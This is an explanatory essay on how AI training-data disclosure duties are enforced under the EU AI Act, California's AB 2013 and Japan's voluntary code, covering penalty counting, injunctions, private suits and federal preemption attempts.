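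Rights holders can write to the EU's AI Office about a provider, but they cannot force it to act. The AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model an express right to complain to the Office about the model's provider, but it gives no similar right to a novelist whose books the provider may have used. National law might give her another route. In Germany, for example, competitors and certain associations can sue a business for breaking rules that regulate market conduct, though no court seems to have decided whether the duty to publish a summary of training data is such a rule.

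### California: a duty without a penalty of its own

AB 2013 does not name a penalty, an enforcer or a deadline for correcting mistakes. By contrast, California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million, and the failed AB 412 would have made developers pay for each day of delay.

Lawyers expect the state to use the Unfair Competition Law instead. This statute prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and California's courts read "unlawful" broadly enough to cover a breach of almost any other law. If Sample-1's developer offers its chatbot to Californians without the documentation that AB 2013 requires, a prosecutor can treat that violation as a breach of the Unfair Competition Law too.

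The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue for civil penalties of up to $2,500 "for each violation", but the law does not define a violation. If a developer's documentation is missing for 100 days and 200,000 Californians use the chatbot in that time, it is unclear whether the developer has committed one violation, 100 or 200,000.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Highest penalty |
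|---|---|---|
| The missing document | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each of AB 2013's twelve topics | 12 | $30,000 |
| Each day | 100 | $250,000 |
| Each Californian user | 200,000 | $500 million |

Courts have counted violations differently from case to case. They counted each day that the online retailer Overstock misled shoppers with its price comparisons, and the company paid $6.8 million. For Johnson & Johnson's deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, they counted each marketing communication as a violation, at $1,250 each, and the company owed $302 million after a 2022 appeal.

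Counting violations by the day seems the best fit for a missing web page. Overstock and Johnson & Johnson misled people through their statements, so it is natural to count the people or messages involved. A company that posts nothing has sent no messages, and most of its users would never have looked for the page. A prosecutor could reply that AB 2013 is meant to inform every user, so every user went without the information. Even then, a judge has to weigh the seriousness, length and wilfulness of the misconduct and what the company can afford, and constitutional limits on excessive fines would rule out anything like $500 million for a missing page.

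A developer that publishes a one-sentence page is harder to punish than one that publishes nothing, because it could call the sentence a "high-level summary", and the prosecutor would have to show which of the twelve topics it had failed to address. That is easy when the page has only one sentence, but much harder with OpenAI's short statement, which touches on nearly every topic.

An injunction, a court order to publish the documentation, may be the more useful remedy. A business that intentionally disobeys an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 for each violation, and for this penalty the statute specifies that each day of continuing misconduct is a separate violation. Continued refusal would therefore be expensive, even for a developer that could accept an uncertain penalty for past violations.

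Private individuals can also sue, but only if they have lost money or property because of the violation. They can get an injunction and their money back, but no damages and no share of the civil penalties. A subscriber might argue that she would not have paid for the chatbot if she had known what it was trained on. She would have to show that the document's absence led her to subscribe, which is difficult if she never looked for it. A novelist whose book is in the data has an even weaker claim, because any money she lost would be due to the copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

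No prosecutor is known to have brought a case over AB 2013 by early December 2026. Prosecutors may prefer to wait for the appeal court's decision in xAI's lawsuit, because the court could strike down the law after they had won penalties under it.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The other threat to AB 2013 comes from the federal government. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a moratorium later tried to add one to that year's defence bill but failed.

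President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. The list was to include laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, as xAI says AB 2013 does. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, possibly including AB 2013.

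An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that AB 2013 conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and it would mostly repeat arguments that xAI has already made. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, so its authority over what AI developers publish about their data is doubtful. Only Congress could clearly override the state laws.

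Even if Congress overrode AB 2013, Californians would keep some of the information, because American companies that sell in Europe would still have to publish the EU summary. OpenAI's EU summary already contains more than its Californian statement. Californians would mainly lose the rules that have no European equivalent, such as the requirement to disclose the "sources or owners" of licensed data. They would also lose the disclosures of companies that don't sell in Europe.

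### When a voluntary rule can matter more

The EU rule has the strongest penalties and the most legal force, followed by California's, with Japan's a distant third. Companies' actions so far match this ranking only loosely.

The EU duty was binding throughout its first year, but most large providers did little about it. Summaries were rare in January 2026 and much more common by the first week of August, just after fines became possible. Some of the increase must come from new models and more thorough searching. Still, several of the largest companies published in the last few weeks before the deadline, which suggests they were responding more to the start of fines than to the duty itself.

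In Japan, SB Intuitions agreed to answer questions about individual web addresses, although the binding EU and California rules don't require this and no regulator could have forced it to. One company is not much evidence, and SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer that sells to Japanese businesses, may have had commercial reasons that Google lacks.

Customers can also make a voluntary rule binding through a contract. A Japanese broadcaster buying an AI video tool could require the supplier to accept the code, answer every item under Principle 1 and update its page with each new model. If the supplier let the page go out of date, the broadcaster could withhold payment or cancel, depending on the terms, without waiting for a government to act. The voluntary code would then affect that supplier more in practice than an EU duty that the AI Office had not yet enforced. The illustrator would also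 benefit, since she could read the same page, but she would depend on the broadcaster to insist on it.
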